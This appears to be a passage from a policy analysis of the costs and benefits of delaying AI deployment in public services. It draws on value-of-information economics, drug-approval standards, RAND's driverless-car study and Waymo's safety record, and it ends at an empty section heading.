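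The dates alone don't show that the Act delayed any public service. The amendment gives suppliers of stand-alone systems 16 more months before the high-risk duties apply, without requiring hospitals or schools to wait before using those systems. Postponing the duties removes one reason to wait, so adding 16 months to every deployment date would get the direction of the effect wrong. To measure the Act's effect, researchers would need to find projects that were otherwise ready and had stopped because of the high-risk rules.

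### How much of the delay is due to safety

Nobody appears to have measured how much of the delay in public-sector AI comes from safety work, but the chest-imaging programme gives a rough upper limit on the delay from local checks. Hospitals obtained their safety and data approvals between contract and clinical use, while they were also connecting the tools and training staff. The approvals could therefore account for at most the length of that stage, and for none of the time before it.

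| Network | Months from programme launch to clinical use | Months after contract | Largest possible share due to local checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14–17 | 6–9 | 43–53% |
| B | 12–17 | 2–7 | 17–41% |
| C | 18 | 4 | 22% |

The true shares are probably well below these limits, because connecting the tools would have taken time even without safety checks. But the table leaves out device approval before the programme began and the time selection panels spent judging clinical quality. Three networks are also too few to represent the NHS, let alone schools or government offices.

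If a system worth £100m a year had a fixed end date and took 18 months to introduce, as network C's did, those 18 months would cost £150m before discounting. Local checks took four months, so they could account for at most £33m of this, and for none of it if the system was being connected during the same four months.

Future programmes could measure the share of the delay caused by each check if hospitals recorded when each step could have begun, when it did begin and when it ended. An evaluator could then calculate when deployment would have started without a given check. The first of these dates is essential because it separates the weeks an application spent waiting for reviewers from the days they spent looking for faults.

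## What waiting can buy

A hospital or government department that delays an AI system for a year to find out whether it works may avoid a loss far larger than the benefit it gives up. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning more instead of deciding now. Information has this value only if it could change the decision, so waiting for a trial of a benefits chatbot only loses time if ministers will launch it whatever the trial finds.

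The option value of waiting is the value of keeping a choice open when acting now would be hard to undo. It depends on the reversal cost, which covers the expense of withdrawing a system after deployment and any harm that nobody can repair. If a department can withdraw a promising system at no reversal cost, it may as well start now and respond to problems if they arise.

### A tool that will probably work

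Suppose a new tool would handle 100,000 cases a year for ten years, with a 70% chance of gaining £300 a case and a 30% chance of losing £500 a case, for instance through errors that staff have to find and correct. For simplicity, this example ignores discounting and the cost of running a trial.

The tool's expected gain is 0.7 × £300 − 0.3 × £500, or £60 a case, so the expected cost of a year's delay is £6m across 100,000 cases. If the tool were certain to work, the gain would be £300 a case and the delay would cost £30m.

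| Choice | Year 1 | Years 2–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt without a trial | £6m | £54m | £60m |
| Wait a year for a conclusive trial | £0 | £189m | £189m |
| Adopt now and run the trial in the first year | £6m | £189m | £195m, less the expected reversal cost |

The trial is worth so much because it lets the department drop a bad tool, which would otherwise lose £50m a year, or £450m over the remaining nine years. A 30% chance of avoiding that loss is worth £135m, the difference between £54m and £189m.

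Adopting now and running the trial at the same time also secures the first year's £6m. However, there is a 30% chance the department will have to withdraw the tool. Adopting with a trial is therefore better than waiting only if withdrawal would cost less than £20m, since 30% of £20m is £6m.

If the chance of success were p, the department could expect to gain £800m × p − £500m by adopting without a trial, and £270m × p by waiting for one. Skipping the trial is better only if p is above 94%.

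Real trials are rarely conclusive. If this trial never rejected a good tool but failed to detect a bad one a fifth of the time, waiting would yield £162m, still far more than £60m.

### When each choice wins

The three choices come from health technology assessment, in which economists judge whether a health service should pay for a new treatment. *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (Eckermann and Willan, 2007) compares them for a treatment that probably works but might not. The blog Healthcare Economist summarises the paper's conclusions. Adopting without a trial is best when the benefit is in little doubt and withdrawal would be expensive. Waiting for a trial is best when doubt is high, patients lose little in the meantime and the trial is quick. Adopting and running a trial together is best when withdrawal is cheap compared with the losses it would prevent.

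Eckermann and Willan showed in *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) that the option value of waiting can be estimated as the value of the information a trial would provide. When adoption is irreversible, a health service should wait if this value exceeds the cost of the trial plus the value of the benefit patients lose during the delay. In their example, the information is worth £135m and patients lose £6m of benefit, so waiting would be worthwhile if the trial cost less than £129m.

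A high reversal cost makes a trial less valuable to a department that has already adopted the tool. If withdrawal costs £50m, dropping the bad tool avoids £450m of losses but saves only £400m overall. The department may even do better to keep a tool it knows to be harmful. If the bad outcome were a loss of £20 a case, withdrawal would avoid only £18m of losses over nine years, less than the £50m it would cost. When nobody can withdraw a system, a trial whose results arrive after adoption has no value for the decision.

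The two main reversal costs in Eckermann's *A tasting of Heath Economics from Theory to Practice* (2008) are correcting public health messages and unrecovered spending on technology and training. The unrecovered spending counts because a health service that had waited for the trial would not have spent the money. For an AI system, a department may also have to rehire staff, restore an old database or reopen past decisions. Cancelling an AI office assistant involves little of this work, while withdrawing a payroll system such as Canada's Phoenix involves a great deal. Analysts should count harm to the public only once, either in the loss per case or in the reversal cost.

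A service cannot always adopt a tool and run a trial of it at the same time. Eckermann points out that patients who can get a promising treatment anyway have little reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it. *Dangerous Omissions* (Griffin, Claxton and colleagues, 2006) adds that adoption can weaken the incentive to pay for research and make further experiments seem unethical. It argues that the cost of adopting should include the value of the information that adoption prevents anyone from gathering. If adoption ruled out a trial of the invented tool, the choice would be between £60m and £189m.

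This problem is often easier to solve for AI in public services. A department that cannot equip all its offices at once can randomly choose which get the AI first and compare them with the rest, as researchers did with clinicians in the Wisconsin trial of AI note-taking.

NICE used two of the approaches in a single decision. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) has a category for tools that "can be used while more evidence is generated". According to pharmaphorum's *AIs can be used for fracture detection, says NICE*, NICE put four tools in this category for two years, subject to regulatory approval, and restricted a fifth to research. The tools assist staff who already read X-rays, so a hospital could probably stop using one without great expense.

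### Trials lose value as they take longer

Some earlier calculations of a trial's value assumed that everyone outside the trial would benefit from its result. Eckermann and Willan pointed out in *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008) that patients treated elsewhere before the result is available cannot benefit, and correcting for this lowers the calculated value of every trial.

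In the example, each extra year of waiting for the result costs £21m. A three-year trial would yield £147m and a five-year trial £105m. If the trial took more than about seven years, the department would do better to adopt the tool without one.

Every trial, however small, needs time for follow-up and analysis, and larger trials usually take longer to recruit. Eckermann and Willan therefore found that accounting for time makes the best trial smaller and makes running no trial the right choice more often.

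This matters for AI because products become obsolete quickly. If the hypothetical tool lasted two years instead of ten, waiting a year for the trial would yield £21m, compared with £12m from adopting the tool without a trial. If it lasted less than about 17 months, the trial would not be worth the wait. A trial can still be worthwhile for a short-lived product if its findings also apply to the next version. Findings about how staff use a tool are more likely to carry over than findings about its error rate.

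Researchers can also save time by stopping a trial as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *A Bayesian decision-theoretic model of sequential experimentation with delayed response* (Chick, Forster and Pertile, 2017) works out when this is better than fixing the number of participants in advance or running no trial. The answer depends partly on how long results take to appear, because a trial may have recruited many people before the first outcomes are known. A trial of time savings could stop early, unlike a breast screening trial that waits for deaths, because a department can see within a day how long a caseworker took over a case.

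### Harms that appear only in use

Some problems do not show up in a trial of any practical size. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but changes people's behaviour once it is widespread. Waiting does not help to find harms that only real use can reveal.

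Gans models two periods. A system brings a benefit b per unit of use and may also cause damage d, which is larger than b. The probability that it is harmful is μ, and wider use in the first period makes it more likely that any harm comes to light. If the system can be withdrawn for free, a planner should adopt it fully in the first period when:

**μ ≤ (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb)**

Here δ is the weight given to the second period. (The draft has d − δb in the denominator, but the expected values in its proof give d + δb.)

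For the invented tool, b is £300 and d is £800, so the net loss is £500. If the department can't learn from using the tool whether it is harmful, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 37.5%. If two years count equally and the first year's use reveals any harm, the limit rises to about 55%. At a probability of 50%, for example, the department expects to lose £10m in the first year and gain £15m in the second, because it would continue only if the tool worked.

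The result changes if the system cannot be withdrawn, or if people can learn about the harm without using it. The table shows how the chance to learn affects the best adoption rate in the first period. An optimist is someone who already expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How people learn about harm | System can be withdrawn | System cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
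| Through laboratory tests or the passage of time | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

Pessimists may adopt a system faster because a little early use could show that it is safe. Gans assumes that a lack of bad news is evidence of safety, which is reasonable only if somebody is looking for harm. An agency can use a system widely without noticing its errors or acting on them, as happened with Michigan's MiDAS system.

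A limited release can reveal harm while exposing fewer people to it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either allow a system or first require a test on a limited group, with the results used to decide whether to release it more widely or withdraw it. In their model, the chance of learning something rises with the number of users, but less than proportionally. Under one plausible setting, a test on a quarter of the users is half as likely to produce information as a full release. If the department tried the invented tool on a tenth of its cases, it would risk losing £5m in the first year instead of £50m.

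Financial regulators already use limited tests of this kind, known as regulatory sandboxes. Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 regulators have adopted them since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015.

Some side effects appear only after many people have used a system for a long time, so neither a small trial nor a quick launch would find them. For such cases, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, recommend a cap on how fast a technology can expand, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when a regulator does not know exactly what a firm knows or wants. For example, a health service might allow a tool in 5% of hospitals for six months, then in 25% if errors stay below a set level. The proof does not show what those percentages should be, and it assumes that nobody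 can scale the technology back.

### Waiting for better and cheaper AI

A department that waits may also get a better product. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI and business software, and discloses that the subject could affect Omega's investments. The paper is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates from real companies.

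A firm that deploys now earns money immediately but pays a large set-up cost. It captures only part of any later improvement if it has built its system around today's AI:

**Level the deployed system reaches = today's level + share captured × improvement**

A firm that waits earns nothing at first but sees how good the next generation of AI is before deciding whether to pay for it. A pilot costs less than deployment and earns nothing directly, but it teaches the firm how to prepare its data, check results and redesign work, so the firm gets more from whatever it deploys later. The table gives the value of each choice in Tewari's units.

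| Expected level of AI next period (today = 1) | Share of improvement captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Faster progress makes all three choices more valuable. But when the firm captures only 20% of the improvement, raising the expected level of progress from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.11 to the value of deploying now and 0.61 to the value of a pilot. The firm therefore has more reason to postpone full deployment. Under Tewari's formula, immediate deployment is best if the firm captures at least 48% of the improvement when the expected level is 1.8, and at least 73% when it is 2.4.

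A pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. A demonstration does not meet this condition if it impresses managers but the firm learns nothing from it about its data or work.

The model needs some changes before a public service could use it. It has to count benefits to patients or claimants as well as the organisation's own earnings, which strengthens the case for deploying now. Tewari notes that competition can make waiting costly, but a benefits office does not lose its claimants to a rival that adopts AI first, so it has less reason to hurry. The model also treats the ability to switch to better AI as free, although a system that allows switching can cost more to build.

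*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. If a technology's damage grows in proportion to its productivity gains, society should respond to faster growth by adopting the technology more slowly while learning about the risks. Rapid progress is not always a reason to delay in either model.

Improvement also changes the worked example. Suppose next year's version of the tool would gain £360 a case if this year's would gain £300, and would be just as harmful if this year's is harmful. Waiting a year for the trial would then yield £227m. A department that adopts this year can gain the same amount plus £6m from the first year, but it will want to leave the first version whatever the trial finds, either to drop the tool or to upgrade. Adopting early is therefore better only if leaving costs less than £6m, compared with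 £20m in the original example.

The price of AI is falling as well. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

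The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates also vary with the test used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one set of maths problems and 3.23-fold on another.

These price falls reduce only part of the cost of a public system. If a department spends £10m a year on running a system and £2m of that pays for the AI model, a 13-fold price cut saves about £1.8m. The other £8m, for staff, training and security, stays the same. A department that starts now and pays the market price for each use will still get the lower price next year, so waiting saves it nothing in later years. Waiting saves more if the alternative is a long contract at today's price.

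Some governments can already get AI tools for almost nothing. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) reports that American federal agencies can get ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for $1 a year and Gemini for 47 cents. These offers are probably meant to win customers and may not last, so an agency that would find it hard to leave should include the likely later price in its reversal cost.

### What early users learn

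Hill uses the electrification of American factories to explain why new technology can take decades to bring much benefit. Electric motors were on sale in the 1880s, but factories gained little from them until the 1920s. At first, owners used a motor to turn the central drive shaft that a steam engine had turned. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

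If AI requires similar changes, a department that starts later may finish its redesign later. Staff have to find out which cases the system handles badly and which checks and other steps they can drop. They can learn some of this from a trial elsewhere, but not all of it, because each office has its own records and rules.

The history of electrification also gives a reason for patience. A factory that bought a motor early but kept its drive shaft gained little from being first, while later factories could copy layouts that others had worked out. The gains came from redesigning the factory, and a department can start some of its own redesign, such as putting its records in order, before it chooses an AI product.

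An early start is worth more if its advantage lasts. Suppose that, if the invented tool works, a department that adopts it a year early gets 10% more from it than a late starter would. If the advantage lasts for two years after the trial, it is worth £4.2m, and adopting with a trial beats waiting if withdrawal costs less than £34m. If it lasts for all nine years, the limit rises to £83m. Both limits leave out the improved version of the tool.

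Hill, whose article introduces a paper supported by the consultancy Accenture, also warns that many government pilots never grow. If everyone is given access instead, staff may save time for themselves while the organisation changes nothing and learns little.

### When a delay teaches nothing

If the department waits a year without running a trial, the hypothetical tool yields £54m instead of £60m, and the department learns nothing about whether the tool works. All of the £135m gain in the example comes from the trial.

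Many real delays produce no evidence on whether the AI helps. NHS networks, for example, spent months choosing chest-imaging software, and that time produced no evidence on whether it helped patients.

A department can learn from other organisations' trials without running its own, but only if somebody runs one and publishes the results. If each department waits for another to go first, none of them learns anything. Griffin and colleagues note that bodies that decide whether to adopt a treatment often cannot order research, so asking for more evidence does not mean anyone will collect it.

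Holding back an official tool may not stop staff from using AI. Hill reports a survey of 1,265 civil servants in which 30% used AI at work, and 59% of those at least sometimes used tools their department had not provided. A department whose staff do this already bears some of the risk but has no records from which to learn what the tools get right or wrong.

A department also gains little by waiting for a study that doesn't measure what it is worried about. A trial that measures only the minutes saved, for example, will not show whether a tool treats some claimants unfairly. Tewari recommends that a firm decide before a pilot which results would lead to deployment and which would end the project. A department can do the same before a delay, and also name who will run the study and when the results are due.

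## How medicines and driverless cars have been judged

Economists have estimated the cost of delay for new medicines since the 1970s, and researchers did the same for driverless cars in 2017. Both groups can draw on long records of deaths and injuries. Driverless taxis have since covered hundreds of millions of miles, so some of the 2017 assumptions can be checked against what has happened.

### Two errors, one of them hard to see

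A regulator can approve a product that is harmful or useless (a Type I error) or hold back one that would have helped (a Type II error). A stricter standard of evidence makes Type I errors rarer but Type II errors more common, unless the regulator also asks for larger trials, which take longer.

Suppose 5,000 people a year die of a disease and a new drug would save 500 of them. If approval comes a year late, 500 people die who would have lived, but nobody can tell which of the 5,000 they were. If the regulator instead approves a drug that destroys the livers of 50 patients, doctors can often identify them, and their families can sue. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok writes that the victims of a withheld drug lie in an "invisible graveyard", and argues that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, therefore has an incentive to be too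 slow. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that behavioural biases distort how the agency weighs risks and benefits.

This incentive does not prove that any particular standard is too strict. Some victims of a bad approval are also hard to identify. If a patient dies after taking a useless drug instead of a good one, the disease appears to be the only cause.

### What the 1962 drug law cost

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress began to require proof that a new drug worked, in addition to proof that it was safe. In a 1973 study of the law's costs, the economist Sam Peltzman counted an average of 42 new chemical compounds a year reaching the market in 1951–62 and 16 a year in 1963–70.

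Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, lists the study's other findings. The law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without making ineffective drugs less common. The illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented had a net cost of $300m–$400m a year, and weaker competition added $50m a year to drug prices.

The estimate depends on how many drugs would have appeared without the law. In a before-and-after comparison, a fall that had other causes, such as companies running out of easy discoveries or becoming more careful after thalidomide, can look like an effect of the law. Launches of less original products, such as new combinations of existing drugs, had already dropped from 352 a year in 1955–58 to 239 in 1959–62, although launches of new compounds had not. Economists later compared the United States with Britain, where the law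 did not apply, and found that drug research had become less productive in both countries, but that the decline was smaller in Britain. The law therefore probably reduced the number of new drugs, though by less than the raw figures suggest.

Peltzman also valued new drugs largely by what buyers were willing to pay. But Congress had acted because doctors and patients could not easily tell whether a drug worked. His method therefore counts keeping a useless drug off the market as a loss if the drug would have sold well. The method is sounder if doctors soon stop prescribing drugs that don't work, but they may not notice when many patients recover or decline anyway.

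Later evidence on faster reviews is mixed. *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Those vaccines still went through large randomised trials, and much of the time saved came from doing steps in parallel that companies normally do one after another. But Harvard Gazette's *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals* (2008) reported research suggesting that fixed review deadlines may have made approved drugs less safe. Shortening the wait between steps can therefore affect safety quite differently from shortening the examination itself.

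### A different standard of proof for each disease

American regulators normally accept a 2.5% chance that a trial will make a useless drug look effective. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate what this limit should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases. Their result is 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual limit, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than usual.

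An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the steps. The cost of rejecting a drug that works depends on how bad the disease is with existing treatment:

**Severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)**

Each year with the disease counts as a fraction of a death, from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. Approving a useless drug harms patients through its side effects. The paper sets this harm at 0.07 for every disease, by applying the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment. It then calculates the trial size and the threshold that minimise the expected harm to patients.

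Their rule is equivalent to approving a drug when the trial leaves the chance that it works above a certain level:

**Chance needed for approval = harm from a useless drug ÷ (harm from a useless drug + severity)**

| Disease | Severity | Chance of working needed for approval | Best limit on approving a useless drug | Patients in each trial group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% | 1,027 |
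| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 37% | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The usual 2.5% is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer.

The model also includes the benefit lost to delay. If a drug works, each extra patient per group postpones its approval and reduces its potential benefit to society by 0.004%. A pancreatic cancer trial with 1,027 patients per group therefore reduces that benefit by about 4%. This is why the best trial is smaller for the more severe disease.

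The thresholds depend heavily on how likely the regulator thinks a drug is to work before the trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of all drugs entering a trial work. If 60% did, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%, so a useless drug would be more likely than not to win approval. Anyone who wanted a lenient standard could therefore get one by arguing that a slightly larger share of drugs work.

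Averages also hide differences between patients with the same disease. Prostate cancer has a low score because many men live with it for years, but a man with an advanced tumour may want the same chance as someone with pancreatic cancer. The model also leaves out the money that a health service spends on useless drugs and could have spent on other patients. Including it would justify a stricter standard than the one in the table.

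Lo said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Clinical trial study design* (2017) that terminally ill patients with no other treatment might reasonably accept more false positives. The FDA has since drafted guidance on using Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence, to judge whether drugs are safe and effective. However, the first approach the draft describes for setting a standard still ties that standard to the conventional false-positive rate.

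### Releasing cars before they are perfect

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, published *The Enemy of Good*, a study of how many lives would be lost by waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars. They compared releasing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They ran the comparison under 500 sets of assumptions. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples:

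| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved in the US by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Releasing driverless cars early saves 520,000 more lives, but very few of them come from the first cars' small safety advantage. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that rate, cars that are 10% safer and drive 1% of all miles would prevent about 37 deaths a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of all miles would prevent about 26,600.

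Most of the difference comes from the assumption that people take decades to switch and cannot begin until the cars go on sale. If use grows in a straight line and then stays at 80%, by 2070 the cars released early will have driven as much as all Americans drive in 24 years, and the cars released late as much as they drive in 12. This two-to-one ratio is close to the ratio of lives saved. Anything that sped up adoption after a late release would therefore reduce the number of lives lost by waiting.

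In the long run, waiting did not save more lives than early release under any of the 500 sets of assumptions. It came closest to matching early release when cars improved quickly without widespread use, which the researchers thought implausible. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that users supply the figures for how fast the cars will spread and improve. The model does not predict these figures but calculates what follows from them, so the 500 results should not be counted as 500 pieces of evidence.

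Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a cautious start would, so the study did not recommend releasing the cars as soon as they drove slightly better than people. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the study concluded that a "middle ground" might save the most lives. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a robotics company and worked on Google's driverless cars, and said this had not influenced the study.

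### Waymo's record

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, the same year as the early release in RAND's example. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year, so adoption has been far slower than in RAND's example.

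Driverless cars have been much safer than in the example. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities, a reduction of 82%. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The human rate for injury crashes includes an estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without that estimate, the reduction would be about 74%.

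In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently checked Waymo's record for 2021–2024. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries.

The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and for the streets where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area. Waymo's cars still had 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in the first comparison and 76% fewer in the second.

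Some of the reduction has little to do with driving skill. About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's sample of crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The average driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The institute found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance.

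A one-year delay to a Waymo service that would replace 10 million miles of human driving would lead to about 31 extra injury crashes. Robotaxis also drive extra miles between passengers, but at Waymo's crash rate the benefit would disappear only if they drove more than five miles for every human mile they replaced. If robotaxis mainly replaced walking or train journeys, they could add to injuries.

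Waymo's record weakens one part of RAND's argument. Its cars became much safer than human drivers while they were still very rare, so large improvements did not require widespread use. The other part of the argument still holds, since every year of slow adoption leaves more of the driving to people. It is unclear how much of that slowness is due to safety rules, because Waymo also has to build its fleet and map each city.

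The backlash that Kalra feared did happen, but it was limited. Teoh and colleagues note that single crashes led Uber and Cruise, two of Waymo's rivals, to close their driverless programmes. Waymo continued to expand.

### The freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that another incident involved Highway Patrol vehicles. Waymo had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but the problem returned. The department called the problem an imminent hazard to public safety.

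The order applied only in California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides elsewhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered them in five areas. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California pause was Waymo's second on the state's freeways that year.

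The 82% reduction cannot show whether the suspension was a mistake, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. A system can be much safer than people in the conditions where researchers have measured it and still fail in new ones. Construction closures are also rare enough that a good average can hide failures there.

The suspension lost far less benefit than withdrawing the whole service would have. Waymo kept its taxis running on city streets, where the evidence was good, and the department can lift the restriction when Waymo shows that it has fixed the fault.

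California also requires evidence before release. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that a company must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for full deployment. At the injury-crash rate Waymo uses for human drivers, 50,000 miles would produce about 0.2 injury crashes, so a car no safer than a human driver would have an 83% chance of finishing a stage without injuring anyone. The test can reveal obvious faults but provides little evidence about injury rates. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that proving reliability on injuries and deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

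### What public services can borrow

The rule for approving drugs also applies to software. If the department cannot learn from using the invented tool, which gains £300 a case or loses £500, the tool needs at least a 62.5% chance of working to justify deployment. If a failure would cost only £20 a case, because staff check every letter the tool drafts, about 6% is enough. Using the same standard of evidence in both cases would either delay the letters or expose claimants to too much risk.

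A government can also copy California's narrow suspension. If an AI system handles changes of address well but makes mistakes about self-employed people's income, the office can move the income cases to staff and leave the rest with the system. This works only if the office has designed the system so that staff can take over one type of case, and still has enough staff who know how to handle it.

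A medicine approved today will contain the same compound in ten years, so its trial stays relevant. The model behind an AI system may change within months, so a trial of it may soon be out of date. An office can rerun a fixed set of old cases after each update, which would catch many new errors but would not show how staff or claimants respond to the new version.

Car crashes are also easier to count than wrong decisions. A crash usually leaves damage, and companies must report it. A wrong refusal of benefits looks the same as a correct one in the office's records unless the claimant appeals. The usual argument about unseen victims therefore has to change for a benefits office, because people harmed by a bad system can be as hard to see as people who would have gained from a good one. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for four years even though its victims received written demands for money.

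An office can count errors by having experienced staff recheck a random sample of decisions without knowing whether AI was involved. Telling a 4% error rate from a 5% one would take about 6,700 rechecked decisions from the AI and as many from human caseworkers. A large benefits agency could do this in months, whereas a car company may need years of driving to compare death rates. Rechecking is harder where the law leaves room for judgement, because two good caseworkers may disagree about the right answer.

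The case for lenient drug standards also relies on patients being able to choose. A dying patient can accept or refuse a risky drug, and a passenger can call a different taxi. Pedestrians cannot choose the cars around them, which is one reason governments regulate driverless cars. Benefit claimants are more like pedestrians, since no other office can pay them. An agency could let them ask for a human caseworker, but people who struggle with forms may be the least likely to know they can ask.

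## How the cost of delay should count in a decision

An estimate of the cost of delay quantifies harm that the public rarely sees. It deserves weight in a decision if the evidence for it is as good as the evidence officials demand about the harm AI might do.

### The case for speed

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* (2026) makes a detailed case for speed in health care, based on the institute's view that governments make two errors.

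The first is that regulators study the harm a new technology might do and give much less attention to the harm that continues without it. Doctors, by contrast, use chemotherapy although it is toxic, because untreated cancer is worse. The institute wants regulators to judge AI against the care patients actually get, which may be very little. Kenya has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people, and the institute estimates that the country could need over 5,000.

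The second error is to examine every tool equally closely. A tool that schedules appointments may have to pass checks designed for one that makes diagnoses on its own. This delays low-risk tools and takes up time reviewers should spend on dangerous ones.

The institute adds that waiting does not keep AI out of health care. Patients already ask consumer chatbots for medical advice, and some clinicians use unapproved AI tools. The institute still supports regulation, and wants independent regulators, standards that rise with the risk, and continued monitoring after release.

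### What the argument leaves out

According to the paper, 8 million people die each year in low- and middle-income countries from conditions that timely, high-quality care could treat. This figure measures unmet need. The number of deaths a delay would cause depends on how many of these deaths AI could prevent.

Suppose that a fifth of the deaths follow a missed or late diagnosis, that AI could reach 30% of those patients and give half of them a timely diagnosis, and that half of those it diagnosed would get treatment that saved them. A one-year delay would then result in 120,000 deaths that AI could have prevented, or 1.5% of the 8 million. These shares are invented, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. Even 120,000 deaths would be a strong argument for speed, so the institute can make its case without the larger number. It does need evidence for each step, because an AI that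 reads X-rays cannot help a patient who has no X-ray machine nearby or no surgeon to operate.

Its evidence is uneven. It presents a 17% fall in deaths as an established effect of San Diego's sepsis alert, although the unadjusted fall was only 8%. It also describes a therapy chatbot with more than 14 million users and reports of better wellbeing, citing the chatbot's own website.

Comparing AI with current practice is sound, but a government can usually improve current practice in other ways. The institute's own example of successful reform is the expansion of community health workers to more than 6 million worldwide, which did not depend on AI. Suppose a clinic could spend £1m on an AI tool that yields 100 QALYs a year or on extra nurses who yield 80. For each year of delay, patients lose 100 QALYs if the money goes unspent, but only 20 if the clinic hires nurses on short contracts until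 the tool is ready. The institute replies that no country can train enough staff to end shortages on this scale within a generation. That is convincing for radiologists in Kenya, but less so for a hospital that could install a simple sepsis alert next month.

The complaint about excessive scrutiny is truer of some local procedures than of the law. The EU's AI Act, for example, reserves its extra duties for high-risk uses. The institute does not measure how many months low-risk tools are delayed. Its two arguments are also in tension, because it acknowledges that many of the tools with the greatest potential carry more risk. The tools that might save many lives still need close examination, and lighter checks on scheduling software, though sensible, would save few.

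### The case for caution

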